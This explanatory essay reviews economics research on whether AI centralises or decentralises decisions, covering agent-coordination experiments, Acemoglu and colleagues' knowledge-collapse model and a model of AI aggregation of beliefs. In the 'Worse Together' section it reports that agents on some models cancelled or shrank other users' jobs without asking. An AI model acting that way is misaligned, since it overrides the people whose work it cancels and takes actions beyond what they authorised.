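The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that AI could decentralise decisions as easily as centralise them. A café chain's headquarters has a great deal of tacit, unwritten knowledge about marketing and supply chains, whereas the franchise manual already spells out much of what a local manager does. If AI makes tacit knowledge transferable, franchisees could acquire what headquarters knows and may no longer need the franchise. An independent restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock in ways that used to require a large company.

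Brynjolfsson and Hitzig anticipated this possibility and argue that the centre keeps its advantage wherever coordination matters a lot, since independent cafés with excellent software still don't buy or advertise together. Goldfarb replies that coordination doesn't need common ownership. Amazon's marketplace and the online shop service Shopify handle payments and logistics for millions of small sellers, who still decide what to sell. This is a counterexample, although a seller who depends on Amazon has to accept Amazon's terms.

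He also argues that AI gives individuals abilities that only organisations used to have, citing an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it. This has mixed effects on distributed problem-solving capacity, because a person who can do without a team is freer to try her own approach but has fewer colleagues to learn from. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has predicted a one-person billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat such a company as a sign of centralisation, while Goldfarb thinks it could just as well be radical decentralisation.

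Finally, he argues that AI may spread quickly and widely, as personal computers and mobile phones did. By late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI. Here the number of suppliers does matter, because Goldfarb's independent restaurant owner needs a good model at a price she can afford. He says wide access depends on several models continuing to compete and on rules that allow open models. He doesn't assume the result would be good, since wide access also gives more people tools for cyberattacks and misinformation.

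The early data on who uses AI partly support both sides. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a US Census Bureau survey and found that workers sometimes use AI when their firm hasn't adopted it, and sometimes don't when it has. It also found that only 18 per cent of firms used AI around the turn of 2026, but those firms had 32 per cent of employment because use was concentrated in large firms. The 18 per cent is far below the 69 per cent that Barrero, Bloom and colleagues found, probably in part because most firms are small.

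*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records to study firms that buy the business version of ChatGPT. Listed American companies that bought it were larger and spent more on research than those that didn't. Inside the firms, people at every level used it, and early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. But message counts don't measure who has the right to decide, and the data leave out personal accounts. Chatterji and colleagues also cite work by Kim and Koning showing that start-ups built around AI are smaller and have fewer layers of management than comparable firms, which is closer to what Goldfarb predicts.

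### Markets create information too

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) objected to the idea that AI could make central planning work. He pointed out that Hayek's argument is about creating information as much as using it. A planner with a perfect record of everything people know today would still lack what they would have learned by trying things. Acemoglu didn't conclude that markets can be left alone. He worried that the companies building AI are themselves centralising information, and that much of humanity could end up getting its information from the same model.

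The Cosmos Institute uses the Walkman as its example. Sony's market research in the late 1970s found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but the company's co-founder, Akio Morita, launched one anyway in 1979. No survey could have revealed the demand, because people wanted the product only once it existed. But Morita was at the top of a large company and overruled the people below him. The story supports having many companies that are free to make different bets, but it is weak evidence about how much freedom each should give its local managers.

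Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model covers part of this, because a manager's effort in it includes learning about her neighbourhood. But the model has only one firm, so it leaves out what firms learn from their rivals' successes and failures. A chain could therefore be right to centralise by the model's standard, even though the industry would try fewer things if every chain centralised and used similar software.

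Simulations can easily fail to test Hayek's point. Fernández Salguero compared a computer planner with simulated markets in an invented economy with 150 sectors, and the planner did better in every world. Its average score for waste and unmet needs, where lower is better, was 0.10, against 0.31 for the ordinary market. But the planner had a table showing what each sector needed from the others, which the firms didn't use, and about 41 per cent of sectors in a typical world had no firm. Fernández Salguero lists these flaws himself and says the result doesn't show planning to be superior.

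### One agent for everyone or one each

AI agents make it possible to compare central and separate decisions directly. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave groups of simulated users a limited resource to share. Either a single agent, the coordinator, served everybody, or each user had a separate agent, and these agents could usually message one another. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, the coordinator did better on average in each setting.

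The gap between the coordinator and the separate agents was widest when 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value, while the separate agents achieved 30 per cent, or 7 per cent if they couldn't communicate. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. This usually raised the group's score, though the users who lost their jobs might have objected.

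In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, the agents had to fit in urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. With Opus 5, when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, a coordinator succeeded in 85 per cent of cases and separate agents in 70 per cent. Missing information explained only part of the gap, because in 80 per cent of the separate agents' failures, one agent had every relevant fact by the end and the patient still had no appointment. In a third setting, where people ordered food or booked trips together, agents often placed the order before reading a message about what somebody wanted.

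Paliskara and colleagues closed much of the gap without a coordinator. Clear rules for the clinic agents, such as booking the patient before ending the call, raised Opus 5's success across all scenarios from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84. In the fourth setting, four programmers' agents competed to get their fixes into a software release. Working separately, they achieved 81 per cent of the possible value, against the coordinator's 92. They reached 97 per cent once they had a list ranking the fixes by importance to the release manager and a lead agent had told them to drop the last fix on it. Opus 5's agents did about as well with the list and no lead.

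That last result resembles Hayek's example of tin users, who can decide for themselves once they have one piece of information about what matters elsewhere. But the information in the experiment came from a manager, whereas prices form without anyone in charge. The agents sharing the computing budget had no price to respond to, since using more of it cost their own user nothing. The experiment also gave the coordinator every user's request from the start, so it tested the benefits of coordination without the difficulty Hayek thought decisive. A real coordinator would have to learn what each user wanted, including things the user hadn't thought to mention.

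Separate agents do not always do worse. The Decoder describes 180 experiments by Google and MIT in which teams of agents did from 81 per cent better to 70 per cent worse than a single agent, depending on the task. Teams did better on work that could be split into parallel parts and worse when each step depended on the one before. The agents in those experiments shared a goal, whereas the agents in *Worse Together* worked for different people. Paliskara and colleagues used the same AI models in both of the arrangements they compared, so the gap came from how the agents divided the decisions and would remain even if each user could choose among fifty suppliers.

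## How accurate AI advice can reduce what a society learns

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café model leaves out what people outside the firm could learn from its managers' efforts. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, build a model around this kind of benefit to study what happens to a community's shared knowledge when AI gives each person good advice about her own situation. In their model, the advice helps the people who first receive it, but very accurate advice can eventually leave everybody worse off than they would be without AI. The work is purely theoretical.

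### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which is useful to a whole community, and context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's situation. A doctor, for example, has to know how a disease works and what symptoms the patient has. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge has no value by itself, because a doctor who records every symptom but misunderstands the disease can't choose a treatment. General knowledge may have some value by itself, since a doctor who knows medicine can offer basic care without a careful examination.

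People gain both kinds of knowledge from the same effort. A doctor who spends an evening on a puzzling case learns about her patient, which helps her the next morning, and also a little about the disease. Her contribution to medical knowledge is too small to affect her own work, but thousands of doctors' contributions keep medicine up to date. This is a learning externality, like the one from the waterworks engineer's forum post. People in the model ignore it completely, so they learn too little even before AI arrives.

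In the basic model, AI supplies only context-specific advice. An AI agent might choose a portfolio that suits one saver's income, plans and tolerance for risk, whereas textbooks and websites already provide general knowledge, such as what a bond is. The better the AI's advice, the less the saver gains from studying her own finances. General knowledge gives her more reason to study them, because if she understands markets, she can do more with the details of her own situation.

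The economist Dani Rodrik describes the temptation to rely on AI in his own work. AI finds data and runs statistical tests for him in under half an hour, a job that would take a research assistant several days, and he can imagine asking it to choose his research questions too. In *To work for us, AI must not think for us*, Rodrik worries that people will lose both the ability to think and the incentive to learn how. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people stay as capable as before but choose to study less because their incentive to learn is weaker.

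### How general knowledge grows and fades

Each person in the model guesses two numbers. One describes the general state of the world and is the same for everybody, and the other describes her own situation. A guess counts as right if it falls within 1 of the true number.

Precision measures how good a guess is. It equals 1 divided by the variance of the error, so a guess with precision 4 has a typical error of about a half. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance that a guess with precision x is right is

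P(x) = 2Φ(√x) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The chance is 68 per cent at precision 1, 84 per cent at 2, 95 per cent at 4 and 97 per cent at 5. Raising precision from 1 to 2 therefore adds 16 percentage points, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 2.

The stock of general knowledge, X, is the precision of the community's guess about the general state of the world. That state drifts as new diseases and new financial products appear, so old knowledge goes out of date. Each period a new generation inherits X, makes some effort and pools what it has learned for the next generation. The stock changes according to

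1/X(next) = 1/(X + k·I·e) + D.

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool their knowledge, and k is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields. D is the variance the drift adds every period. Learning raises precision by k·I·e, and then the drift lowers it.

If D is 0.1, the stock can never exceed 10, however hard people work. To hold it at 4, each generation has to add about 2.7. If generations add only 1 each, the stock falls to 3.3 in the next period and eventually settles at 2.7. If they add nothing, the stock falls from 4 to 0.8 over ten periods and the chance of getting the general part right drops from 95 to 63 per cent, a decline gradual enough to be easy to miss.

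### How much effort people choose

A person's precision about her own situation is Y = B + j·e + A. B is what she knows to begin with, j·e is what she learns through effort, and A is the accuracy of the AI's advice, measured as precision. Effort costs her e^c/c, where c is a number above 1. If c is only just above 1, extra effort gets harder very gradually. She works until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in:

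V × P(X) × j × p(Y) = e^(c−1).

The left side is the reward for the last bit of effort and the right side is its cost. V is the extra value of getting both guesses right, P(X) is the chance that the general guess is right, and p(Y) is how much a little more precision raises the chance that the personal guess is right. More general knowledge increases the reward. More accurate AI reduces it, because p(Y) shrinks as Y grows. Study that takes a person from precision 1 to 2 is worth 16 points, but if AI has already brought her to 4, the same study is worth 2.

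The elasticity of effort, 1/(c−1), measures how strongly effort responds to its reward. At c = 2 it is 1, so a 10 per cent cut in the reward reduces effort by 10 per cent. At c = 1.2 it is 5, and the same cut reduces effort by 41 per cent, since 0.9⁵ is about 0.59.

### Why an elasticity of 4 matters

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that general knowledge can collapse to zero at a finite level of AI accuracy only if the elasticity is above 4. This threshold comes from how the model behaves when the stock of general knowledge, X, is close to zero. The additions needed to keep a small stock steady are roughly D × X². The chance of a right general guess, and therefore the reward for effort, is roughly proportional to the square root of X.

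Suppose the stock of knowledge falls to a quarter of its previous size. Maintaining it now takes only a sixteenth of the previous effort, but the reward for effort halves. With an elasticity of 3, effort falls to an eighth (½ × ½ × ½), which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to a thirty-second, which is half of what is needed, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

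Below 4, the stock settles at the same positive level wherever it starts. More accurate AI lowers that level, which approaches zero as accuracy rises without limit but never reaches it.

Above 4, there is a tipping point in a community's general knowledge. A community that starts with more than this climbs to a high steady state, and one that starts with less slides towards zero. More accurate AI lowers the high steady state and raises the tipping point. At a certain accuracy the two meet, and beyond it every community slides towards zero, whatever it knew at the start. Acemoglu and colleagues call this endpoint knowledge collapse. AI may still give excellent personal advice then, but nobody has the general knowledge needed to use it.

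### Why welfare rises and then falls

A worked example shows how accuracy can help and then harm. It sets c to 1.2, which makes the elasticity 5. The other numbers are invented. D is 0.1, B, V, j and k are all 1, and 1.2 million people pool their knowledge. A task succeeds only if both guesses are right. Solving the two equations gives these long-run results.

| AI accuracy (A) | General knowledge (X) | General guess right | Personal guess right | Both right |
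|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 68% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 99.8% | 78% | 78% |
| 1 | 6.7 | 99% | 84% | 83% |
| 1.25 | 5.0 | 98% | 87% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 3.3 | 93% | 89% | 83% |
| 1.75 | 1.7 | 80% | 90% | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 92% | 0% |

Effort reduces welfare too little here to affect the comparison, so the last column measures welfare. Welfare peaks at an accuracy of about 1.25. As accuracy crosses the collapse threshold of about 1.86, people's long-run success rate drops suddenly from about one half to zero.

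Raising the accuracy of AI advice from 1 to 1.25 adds over 2 percentage points to the chance of a right personal guess and takes less than 2 from the chance of a right general guess. Raising it from 1.5 to 1.75 adds less than 2 points to the personal chance and takes 13 from the general one. Advice that is already good has little room to improve, while a community with little general knowledge left suffers more from each further loss. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, at any elasticity, welfare rises to a single peak and then falls as accuracy increases, provided people already know a modest amount about their own situation.

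If AI with an accuracy of 2 arrives in the community that had no AI, the first generation succeeds 92 per cent of the time instead of 68 per cent. Each later generation does a little worse than the one before. The first eleven still do better than they would have without AI, and the twelfth is the first to do worse. The model doesn't specify how long a generation lasts, so eleven generations could mean eleven years or several centuries.

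Acemoglu and colleagues compare policies by long-run average welfare, which gives those eleven generations no weight. That is a reasonable way to find where a society ends up, but it can't show whether the early gains justify the later loss.

### One large pool and any number of suppliers

In this model, having more people pool their knowledge always helps. It enlarges the stock, encourages effort, lowers the tipping point and raises the accuracy at which collapse becomes certain. In the example, with AI of accuracy 1.5, a pool of 1.2 million people succeeds 83 per cent of the time. If they split into ten pools of 120,000, the collapse threshold for each falls to 1.20, so all ten collapse.

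The gains from pooling diminish quickly, however. For very large pools, the collapse threshold grows like 2(c−1) × ln I, where ln is the natural logarithm. At c = 1.2, making the pool ten times larger eventually adds about 0.92 to the threshold. In the example, going from 1.2 million to 12 million people adds only 0.70. A community whose AI kept improving at a steady pace would need an exponentially growing pool to avoid collapse.

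The best accuracy grows more slowly than the threshold, like 2(c−1)/c × ln I. The ratio of the best accuracy to the threshold tends to 1/c, which is 83 per cent at c = 1.2, but in the example it is still only about two-thirds. Even a planner with a very large pool would therefore want AI accuracy well below the point of collapse.

This result favours one large pool of shared knowledge over many small ones, so critics of centralisation can't use the model to argue for splitting knowledge up. But the result follows largely from how Acemoglu and colleagues set up the model. Every group is trying to learn the same general fact, and people's mistakes are independent, so merging two groups can only improve their guess.

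A shared pool also doesn't need a single owner. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary from the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, gives public forums, professional networks, open repositories and internet search as examples of good pooling. A company that collects its users' questions and keeps what it learns to itself doesn't pool knowledge in this sense, because in the paper's model the pooled knowledge goes back to everyone in the pool.

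The model represents AI advice by a single number, its accuracy, and does not include the companies that supply it. Fifty suppliers offering an accuracy of 2 would therefore do the same damage as one. The loss comes from the use of accurate advice, so breaking up the largest AI companies wouldn't prevent it. Competition could make the collapse happen sooner if rivals improved their advice faster than a monopolist would.

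### The proposed cap on accuracy

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who makes AI advice less accurate by adding random noise, which economists call garbling. Noise with variance v lowers the accuracy from A to 1/(1/A + v). In the example, noise with a variance of 0.3 would reduce the accuracy from 2 to the best level, 1.25.

The paper describes a policy in two phases. The regulator first blocks AI advice entirely, so that people have to learn for themselves, until general knowledge has recovered. It then allows AI back with accuracy permanently capped at the best level, or with no cap if AI is less accurate than that. The Stone Center's summary says that a two-phase policy is generally necessary, but in the paper the regulator can skip the moratorium if knowledge is still above the tipping point that applies under the cap. In the worked example that point is about 0.003, so a moratorium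 would matter only after knowledge had almost vanished. A moratorium also can't restore a community's knowledge once it has fallen below the tipping point for a world without AI.

A cap that reduced accuracy from 2 to 1.25 in the example would cut the current generation's success rate from 92 to 86 per cent for the benefit of people born much later. Some of the failures might be medical.

In their critical appraisal *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (July 2026), Kallel and El Louadi think a general cap is politically unrealistic. No developer wants to make its product worse, and one that did so alone would lose customers. Governments would need an international agreement on something hard to define and harder to check, since a model can be accurate in one respect and poor in another. Kallel and El Louadi see more hope in rules for particular professions, which already limit the form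 some advice can take, and in warnings like those on medicines.

Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, adds that the American economy specialises in finance, media and data, which earn money from predicting individuals' behaviour. The country with the most influence over AI therefore has little reason to restrain such predictions. He proposes strengthening public institutions that check claims and reward people for verifying them. Much of his wider argument about American power is conjecture, but paying for verification is a plausible way to support the pool.

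Concentration doesn't cause the problem, but it may make a cap easier to enforce. A regulator could inspect three companies more easily than fifty, and could do little about open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Better pooling needs no such enforcement and, unlike a cap, doesn't deprive anyone of accurate advice. Kallel and El Louadi think better pooling is the more promising half of the paper's recommendations.

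### Does effort fall that sharply?

Kallel and El Louadi object to popular summaries that treated collapse as a mathematical certainty, because collapse in the model depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. They expect this elasticity to vary by occupation. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences to keep, reputations to protect and lawsuits to fear, and AI doesn't remove these reasons to keep learning. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention that compulsory medical training sets a minimum level of effort.

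An elasticity of 4 is a demanding requirement, since studies of individual workers usually find that working hours respond to pay with an elasticity below 1. Learning could respond more strongly, because people can stop studying more easily than they can leave a job, but this is a guess.

The elasticity also affects how worrying the model is in the milder case. Acemoglu and colleagues show that there is a best finite accuracy even when the elasticity is low. But if c is 2 in the worked example and nothing else changes, the best accuracy rises from 1.25 to about 12. Personal advice is then right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so a limit at that point would hardly matter because better AI could add almost nothing.

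Kallel and El Louadi suggest estimating the response by comparing teams or firms that introduce AI at different times and counting their contributions to public knowledge, such as documentation and answers to strangers' questions. Activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow has fallen since ChatGPT appeared, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats, where researchers can't count it. A study should also separate people who contribute less from those who stop altogether, and run for years, because habits and institutions adjust slowly.

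Even a good study of this kind wouldn't directly show whether the elasticity is above 4. Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, but the model's condition concerns the response of effort to its reward. To convert one into the other, a researcher would also have to know how much each improvement in AI reduces that reward.

People in the model also cannot spend the time they save on harder problems, because everyone has one task and one kind of effort. If the waterworks engineer stopped tracing routine faults and wrote a guide to the difficult ones, general knowledge could grow while her total effort fell. Kallel and El Louadi say that the mechanism would fail outright if people did this systematically.

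Acemoglu and colleagues relax part of this assumption by letting contributions to general knowledge depend less on effort. If halving effort reduces contributions by only about 30 per cent, a tipping point appears only if the elasticity exceeds 8. If contributions don't depend on effort, accurate advice can't reduce them. A community could aim for this by separating knowledge sharing from individual problem-solving, for example by employing people to write up cases.

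### Who else adds to general knowledge?

The basic model assumes that general knowledge comes only from people's effort. This is probably its weakest assumption, since AI has already made discoveries. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures as an example. They add that AI could help people share more of what they learn. A doctor without time to write up an unusual case might do so if AI produced the first draft.

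Acemoglu and colleagues consider the first possibility in an extension on synthetic data, meaning information that AI generates without human learning. They add a fixed amount, s, to what each generation contributes, so that k·I·e becomes k·I·e + s. The stock can then never fall to zero, but more accurate advice still lowers it. They conclude that their main results hold as long as synthetic data can't fully replace human knowledge.

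That result covers the stock of knowledge and people's effort but not welfare, which can behave differently. Suppose AI adds 1 unit to the stock each generation in the worked example, about a thousandth of what people contributed before they had AI. Even if people stop learning entirely, the stock settles at 2.7 and the general guess is right 90 per cent of the time. Extremely accurate personal advice then gives a success rate of 90 per cent, against about 85 per cent for advice with an accuracy of 1.25. In this case the most accurate AI is best, so the argument for a cap on accuracy no longer holds.

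The example makes this look easier than it is, because knowledge in it has a low ceiling and the last few units of precision add little. But it shows how much depends on AI contributing almost nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues think that is realistic where checking a claim is slow or expensive, but not in games and mathematical proofs, where a computer can check an answer immediately. The model may therefore apply better to medical judgement or investment than to mathematics.

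A further extension lets AI improve pooling as it becomes more accurate. General knowledge still fades as accuracy rises, provided that pooling capacity doesn't grow too fast. How fast it would have to grow to escape this result again depends on the elasticity. Each extra unit of accuracy would have to multiply the effective size of the pool by about 12 at c = 1.2, but only by about 1.6 at c = 2.

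People could also provide the missing contributions. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model is made up of identical people who live for one period and learn only for their own benefit. Real communities include older people who put much of their effort into passing on what they know. She draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes's research on grandmothers, which found that about a third of adult women in every human population studied are past childbearing age and still productive. Senior doctors and engineers who train beginners play a similar role, and AI advice doesn't remove their reason for doing it.

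Robbins notes that such people have the same effect in the equations as synthetic data, because they add knowledge even when everyone else has stopped learning. In the worked example, if one person in a thousand kept up the effort everyone made before AI, the community would gain almost exactly the 1 unit that made the cap unnecessary. She would rather create senior posts for checking and correcting AI output than deliberately make AI worse.

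Her objection is strong for the first generation or two but weaker after that, because AI may take over the jobs in which beginners become experts, as in the earlier example of the shrinking engineering trade. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Enrique Ide in which firms that automate entry-level tasks disrupt the transfer of tacit knowledge from experts to novices. Robbins's posts would therefore help only if somebody also paid to train people to fill them.

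Kallel and El Louadi raise two broader doubts. The model has only two fixed kinds of knowledge, so it leaves out any gain from new skills, such as judging and directing AI. People have also predicted mental decline before. Plato's Socrates feared that writing would weaken memory, and later generations worried about printing and the internet, yet knowledge grew. That record is a reason to be cautious about any new alarm, but AI, unlike writing, can reach conclusions for people as well as store them.

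### Collapse through narrower or worse AI output

Before Acemoglu and colleagues used the phrase "knowledge collapse", Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) used it differently, to mean a narrowing of the range of things people know. Language models tend to repeat what is common in their training data, so people who rely on them often see popular ideas and rarely see unusual ones. Over time, they may conclude that the unusual ideas never had much value.

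He simulated a community whose members could either use traditional methods, which draw on the full range of knowledge, or pay less for AI that draws mostly on the middle of it. When AI was 20 per cent cheaper, the community's beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than when AI was no cheaper. Collapse depended on whether members knew enough about the value of rare ideas to choose the more expensive methods.

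The remedies differ as well. Peterson's community loses knowledge because AI leaves things out, so a model with more varied output would help. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the advice has no such bias and does harm because it is accurate. A cap on accuracy would not help with Peterson's problem, since noisier advice isn't more varied in any useful way. More human effort could help in both cases, but only if some of it went into looking where AI doesn't.

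AI itself can also get worse, because training on text that earlier models wrote can make a model's output less accurate and less diverse. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) study this problem in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*. Each person gains by using AI, but everyone's use adds AI-written text to future training data. The effect on welfare depends on how badly the models deteriorate and on how much incentive people had to do the task without AI.

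Kallel and El Louadi treat an eventual decline in the quality of AI advice as the most distinctive prediction of Acemoglu and colleagues' theory. But accuracy is a constant in the theory's equations, and advice becomes useless there only because people can no longer apply it. A fall in the quality of AI output would be better evidence for Baumann and colleagues' account. Evidence for Acemoglu and colleagues' theory would be a community that gets excellent advice about each case but makes worse decisions with it than its predecessors did.

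## One global system compared with many local ones

In the knowledge-collapse model, AI advice has a fixed accuracy and comes from outside the community. Real AI systems learn from what people write, and people increasingly write what AI has told them. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this loop. In its model, people keep their incentive to learn, but some people's information can end up with too much weight and other people's with too little.

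### How people and an AI influence each other

The model describes people who want to learn an unknown number, such as the share of a region's wells that contain arsenic. Each person starts with one hint. The hints are equally reliable and correct on average. After that, people learn only by talking. In every round, each person adopts a weighted average of the beliefs of the people she listens to, a rule economists call DeGroot learning. As long as some chain of contacts links everybody, all beliefs settle on one number, called the consensus.

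The best way to use the hints would be to take their simple average. The learning gap is the distance between the consensus and that average.

Acemoglu and colleagues then add an aggregator, an AI that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. With a majority group and a minority group, three equations describe each round:

training mix = w × majority's belief + (1 − w) × minority's belief

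AI's next output = (1 − u) × its last output + u × training mix

person's next belief = (1 − b) × average of her contacts' beliefs + b × AI's last output

Here w is the training weight on the majority, which may be high because the majority writes more online or because a developer chose it. The updating speed, u, is the share of its output that the AI replaces each round, and b is how much a person relies on the AI. The AI's first output is a mix of the original hints, weighted as in training.

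### A majority and a minority

Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority, and two people in the same group are five times as likely to be in contact as two people from different groups. A majority member then has ten contacts in her own group for each one in the minority, so she gives the minority 1/11 of her attention. A minority member has five contacts in her own group for every two in the majority, so she gives the majority 2/7 of hers.

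To see how much each group's information counts, let the majority's hints average 1 and the minority's 0. The simple average of all the hints is then 2/3, and the consensus equals the majority's share of total influence. Without AI, the majority has 22/7 times the minority's influence, because 2/7 is 22/7 times as large as 1/11. Its share is therefore 22/29, so the consensus is 0.759, which exceeds the simple average by a learning gap of 0.092.

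Now add an AI with w = 2/3, and set updating speed and everyone's reliance to 0.5.

| Round | Majority's belief | Minority's belief | AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | none yet |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.760 | 0.565 | 0.684 |
| 3 | 0.713 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| Long run | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.692 |

The learning gap falls to 0.025. The paper's Theorem 1 gives the long-run consensus for any network, and the formula becomes simple when both groups rely on the AI equally. The consensus is then a weighted average of w and the consensus without AI. In this example,

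consensus = 0.726 × w + 0.274 × 0.759.

| Training weight on the majority (w) | Consensus | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.759 | 0.092 |
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.096 |
| 0.632 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0.692 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 | 0.789 | 0.122 |
| 0.9 | 0.861 | 0.195 |

The best weight for the majority is a little below its share of the population, because the AI has to offset the majority's advantage in ordinary conversation. Giving the two groups equal weight overcorrects and does slightly worse than having no AI.

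With w = 0.9, the gap is more than twice as large as without AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, when both groups rely on the AI equally, training this tilted towards the majority always makes learning worse. For a majority twice the size of the minority, the result holds for any w above 0.8. The damage also grows with segregation, because majority members repeat their views to one another and the AI repeats them to everyone. With w = 0.9, the gap is 0.157 when contacts within a group are twice as likely as contacts across groups, and 0.212 when they are ten times as likely.

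Favouring the minority in training is not a safe remedy. Suppose w is 0.4 and people rely on the AI only lightly (b = 0.1).

| How much likelier contacts are within a group | Gap without AI | Gap with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.013 | 0.035 |
| 5 times | 0.092 | 0.010 |
| 40 times | 0.127 | 0.139 |

Minority-weighted training helps only when the groups mix to a moderate degree. If they mix freely, the AI has little to correct and overcorrects. If they hardly talk, the AI becomes their main channel to each other, and its tilt dominates the consensus. A developer who wants to treat a minority fairly would therefore need to know how segregated its users are.

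### Why a fast-updating system is fragile

Developers don't know how segregated the groups are or how much each group relies on their product, so Acemoglu and colleagues set a stricter test. A training weight passes only if it narrows the gap at every degree of segregation within a range and at every level of reliance in each group. They prove that a range of weights passes this test below a threshold speed, and that no range passes above it. The threshold is never above 0.5.

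The proposed explanation is feedback. A fast AI stays close to what people currently believe, which already reflects the majority's advantage in conversation and the AI's own earlier output. Small differences in who uses the AI can then push the consensus either way. In the example, w = 2/3 narrowed the gap when everybody's reliance was 0.5. If the majority's reliance is 0.1 and the minority's is 0.9, the gap is 0.101, wider than without AI, because the minority mostly repeats the AI while the majority keeps talking among itself. Lowering w to 0.55 fixes this, but if the reliance figures are reversed, the gap becomes 0.115.

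A weight of 0.6 works in both cases, with gaps of 0.068 and 0.080. It fails only when reliance is even more uneven. For example, the gap is about 0.107 when the majority ignores the AI almost completely and the minority's reliance is 0.5. The theorem is therefore partly a result about extremes, since one unlikely pattern of use is enough for a design to fail.

The range of possible segregation levels matters just as much. If developers know that contacts are five times more likely within a group than between groups, the threshold speed in the example is about 0.31, and at a speed of 0.1 any weight between 0.583 and 0.691 works at all levels of reliance. But the theorem assumes a range that includes very segregated societies. If contacts within a group could be from 5 to 41 times more likely, the threshold falls to about 0.02, so the AI could replace only about 2 per cent of its output each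 round.

This fragility does not appear if both groups rely on the AI equally. Setting w to the majority's share of the population then always narrows the gap, at any update speed and any degree of segregation, because the consensus must lie between w and the consensus without AI. A developer might therefore gain more from finding out who uses its product than from slowing down its updates.

Slow updating also looks better in this model than it would in practice, because people get no new hints after the start and the number they are trying to learn never changes. A very slow AI keeps repeating its first summary, made before conversation distorted anyone's beliefs. If the wells were becoming more contaminated every year, the same AI would be out of date. A round in the model also has no set length in real time, so the model can't show whether a company that releases a new AI model every few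 months is updating too fast.

### Two topics and two local aggregators

The other half of the paper compares one global aggregator with several local ones, each of which learns from the group that knows its topic. The local aggregators need not be AI. Acemoglu and colleagues mention newspapers, professional bodies and local associations. The forum where the waterworks engineer posted her fix would also count.

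Suppose the same groups as before have hints about different topics, such as the local job market for the majority and a disease outbreak for the minority. The true value for each topic is 1, and everyone starts with a belief of 0 on the topic they know nothing about. Reliance on a local aggregator is 0.5 in the group that knows the aggregator's topic and 0.3 in the other group. The global AI has w = 2/3 on both topics, and everyone's reliance on it is 0.5.

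| System | Gap on the majority's topic | Gap on the minority's topic |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 0.241 | 0.759 |
| One global aggregator | 0.308 | 0.692 |
| Two local aggregators | 0.073 | 0.245 |

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local aggregators narrow the gap on every topic, whatever the updating speed and degree of segregation, and that replacing them with one global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic. The second proof starts from the fact that a global design gives the majority the same share of influence on both topics. If that share is 0.7, the gap is 0.3 on the topic the majority knows, because the other 0.3 of influence belongs to people who know nothing about it. On the minority's topic the gap is 0.7. The two gaps always add up to 1, with a global aggregator or with none. Local aggregators narrow both gaps, so theirs add up to less than 1 (about 0.32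 here), and a global design can't match them on both topics.

A global AI can match local aggregators on one topic. If it trained only on the majority (w = 1), the gap on the majority's topic would be 0.066, slightly smaller than with a local aggregator, but the gap on the minority's topic would be 0.934.

### The right experts, and who trusts them

The paper assumes that each local aggregator learns from the right people. If the aggregator for the majority's topic learned from the minority instead, the gap on that topic would be 0.735, about three times as large as with no aggregator. This assumption is demanding because somebody has to know in advance who the experts are. The groups in the paper can also be ideological camps, and a local model that learned a camp's mistaken beliefs about medicine would spread them efficiently.

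The paper also assumes that the people who rely most on a local aggregator are those who know its topic. This assumption matters much less in the example. If reliance on the aggregator for the majority's topic is 0.3 in the majority and 0.5 in the minority, the gap is 0.090, still far below the 0.241 without an aggregator.

The size of the gaps depends heavily on how the model represents ignorance. A person who knows nothing about an outbreak holds a belief of 0, and her contacts average that in as if it were evidence. In reality she might say she doesn't know, and her contacts would ask somebody else. If they did, the gaps without an aggregator would be much smaller, and so would the advantage of local aggregators.

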